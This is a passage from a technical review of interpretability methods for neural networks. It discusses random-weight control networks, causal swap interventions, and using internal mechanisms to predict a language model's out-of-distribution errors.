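In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. This is reassuring, but it doesn't settle the earlier dispute, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected few illusions, rather than inside MLP blocks. Liu and Chen's detector would also have missed many pathways that keep each neuron within its range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful swaps on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious, but only in a search from which Liu and Chen had deliberately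 excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

These tests can reject some explanations that pass an ordinary swap. But researchers can't simply require every intervention to stay within natural states, because in the network with two paths, that rule would forbid all the interventions that separated {A} from {B}.

### Random networks as controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without a correction for the number of comparisons, found "activity" related to the people's emotions. The equivalent for neural networks is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. If k of N random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

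p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this to probing. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The random copies had learned nothing about either task, but different words still produce different activations in them, so a probe can learn which words tend to go with which label.

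A test that also passes on random networks therefore does not show that its success depends on anything the network learned. The information may still be present. In the part-of-speech example, much of it probably is, because the input words carry it and the random layers preserve it.

What the control can rule out depends on which weights the experimenter randomises. In studying how a small Pythia model represents the locations of places, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers after them. Probes on the word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than that, so those layers seem to add something. An experimenter who compared the trained model with guessing instead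 would have credited those layers with structure that was already in the word vectors.

Causal tests need the same control, because Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores on untrained Pythia models. Makelov and colleagues randomised only the weights of the MLP block in GPT-2 small where they had found the misleading direction, and then found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful swap in that block is therefore no evidence of what the block learned, although the rest of the model was still trained and had to respond to the swap.

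Comparison with random networks can show that a test is too easy to pass, but it can't rank the explanations that beat this baseline. A network with random weights would be unlikely to compute X through a single node, so {A} and {B} would both look strong by comparison.

### Prediction on new inputs

An explanation that fits a network by accident should fail on inputs that weren't used to find it. This old idea about scientific theories might let us sort explanations without relying on the analyst's taste. Wu and colleagues likewise insist that researchers fit directions on many examples and test them on others.

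Ordinary held-out examples may not be enough to choose between explanations. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on sentences with new names, places and templates, and the direction still shifted the model's preference. A harder test is to predict from the model's internal activity when it will make mistakes.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: indirect object identification, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, recalling facts about entities, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction. For each task, they took a candidate algorithm from earlier work and located its variables with distributed alignment search. They then changed the inputs in two ways per task, such as by using names from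 another language or adding typos, and predicted whether each of the model's answers would be correct.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from the new input, inserts it into runs on several inputs that the model is known to get right, and counts how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the inserted value rarely has the expected effect, the model probably did not compute the variable properly on the new input, so its answer there is probably wrong.

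They compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict correctness. Half of the answers in each test set were wrong, and guessing would score an AUROC of 0.5. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. On indirect object identification with names from another language, it scored 0.997, while the best confidence score reached 0.767. The margin was much smaller on exam questions with distracting text added, where the scores were 0.810 and 0.770.

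Counterfactual simulation uses different variables from the other methods, but it also uses extra runs and knowledge of the task, so comparing probes with one another is a fairer way to judge the variables. Averaged over the ten settings, a probe scored 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 on the activations at the last token of the prompt, and 0.68 on activations that play no known part in the algorithm. The causal variables had no clear advantage over the last token on the exam questions or the instruction task, where researchers know least about the mechanism. So variables that pass a causal test tend to be better predictors, but the benefit depends on the task.

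This is good evidence that causal tests find something that matters beyond the original inputs. It is weaker evidence that prediction can distinguish between rival explanations, because Huang and colleagues used one algorithm per task and never compared two successful ones.

Huang and colleagues compared different locations for the same variable. Locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship broke down near 100%. Some variables in early layers passed almost every swap and still predicted correctness poorly. Prediction can therefore separate variables that the causal test scores alike. But Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables properly whether or not its final answer is right. If so, the errors arise later, and an early variable may be a real part of the mechanism even though it predicts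 correctness poorly. They recommend preferring the better predictor when two locations score equally, which makes sense for catching errors.

The method also inherits the restriction to linear maps from distributed alignment search, so its predictions may be poor even if the algorithm is right, because the search missed a curved variable. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps to avoid the free-map problem. Good predictions from a linear map support that choice for the task tested, but they don't show that a linear map would be right for another task.

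Researchers must also decide which new inputs to test. Huang and colleagues chose changes that shouldn't affect the correct method, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign, and kept those that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. Both decisions make sense for studying errors, but they assume that a model will usually get the answer wrong when it stops using the known mechanism. A model with a second mechanism might still get it right.

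In the network with two paths, new inputs can distinguish between the explanations if one path fails while the other works. Suppose that X is 1 on some unusual input, and B copies it but A does not. The explanation {A} predicts an output of 0, while {B} and {A, B} predict 1. The network outputs 1, which rules out {A}. An input on which only B fails would rule out {B}. These inputs provide the same evidence as the interventions in the table, without forcing the network into an unnatural state.

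If no possible input makes A and B disagree, the three explanations predict the same behaviour from the unmodified network on every input. They still differ over what would happen if someone damaged or edited one path, or trained the network further. A researcher who plans to do any of these things can find out which explanation is right by trying it. A researcher who only wants to predict the unmodified network has no reason to test further, because all three explanations serve equally well.
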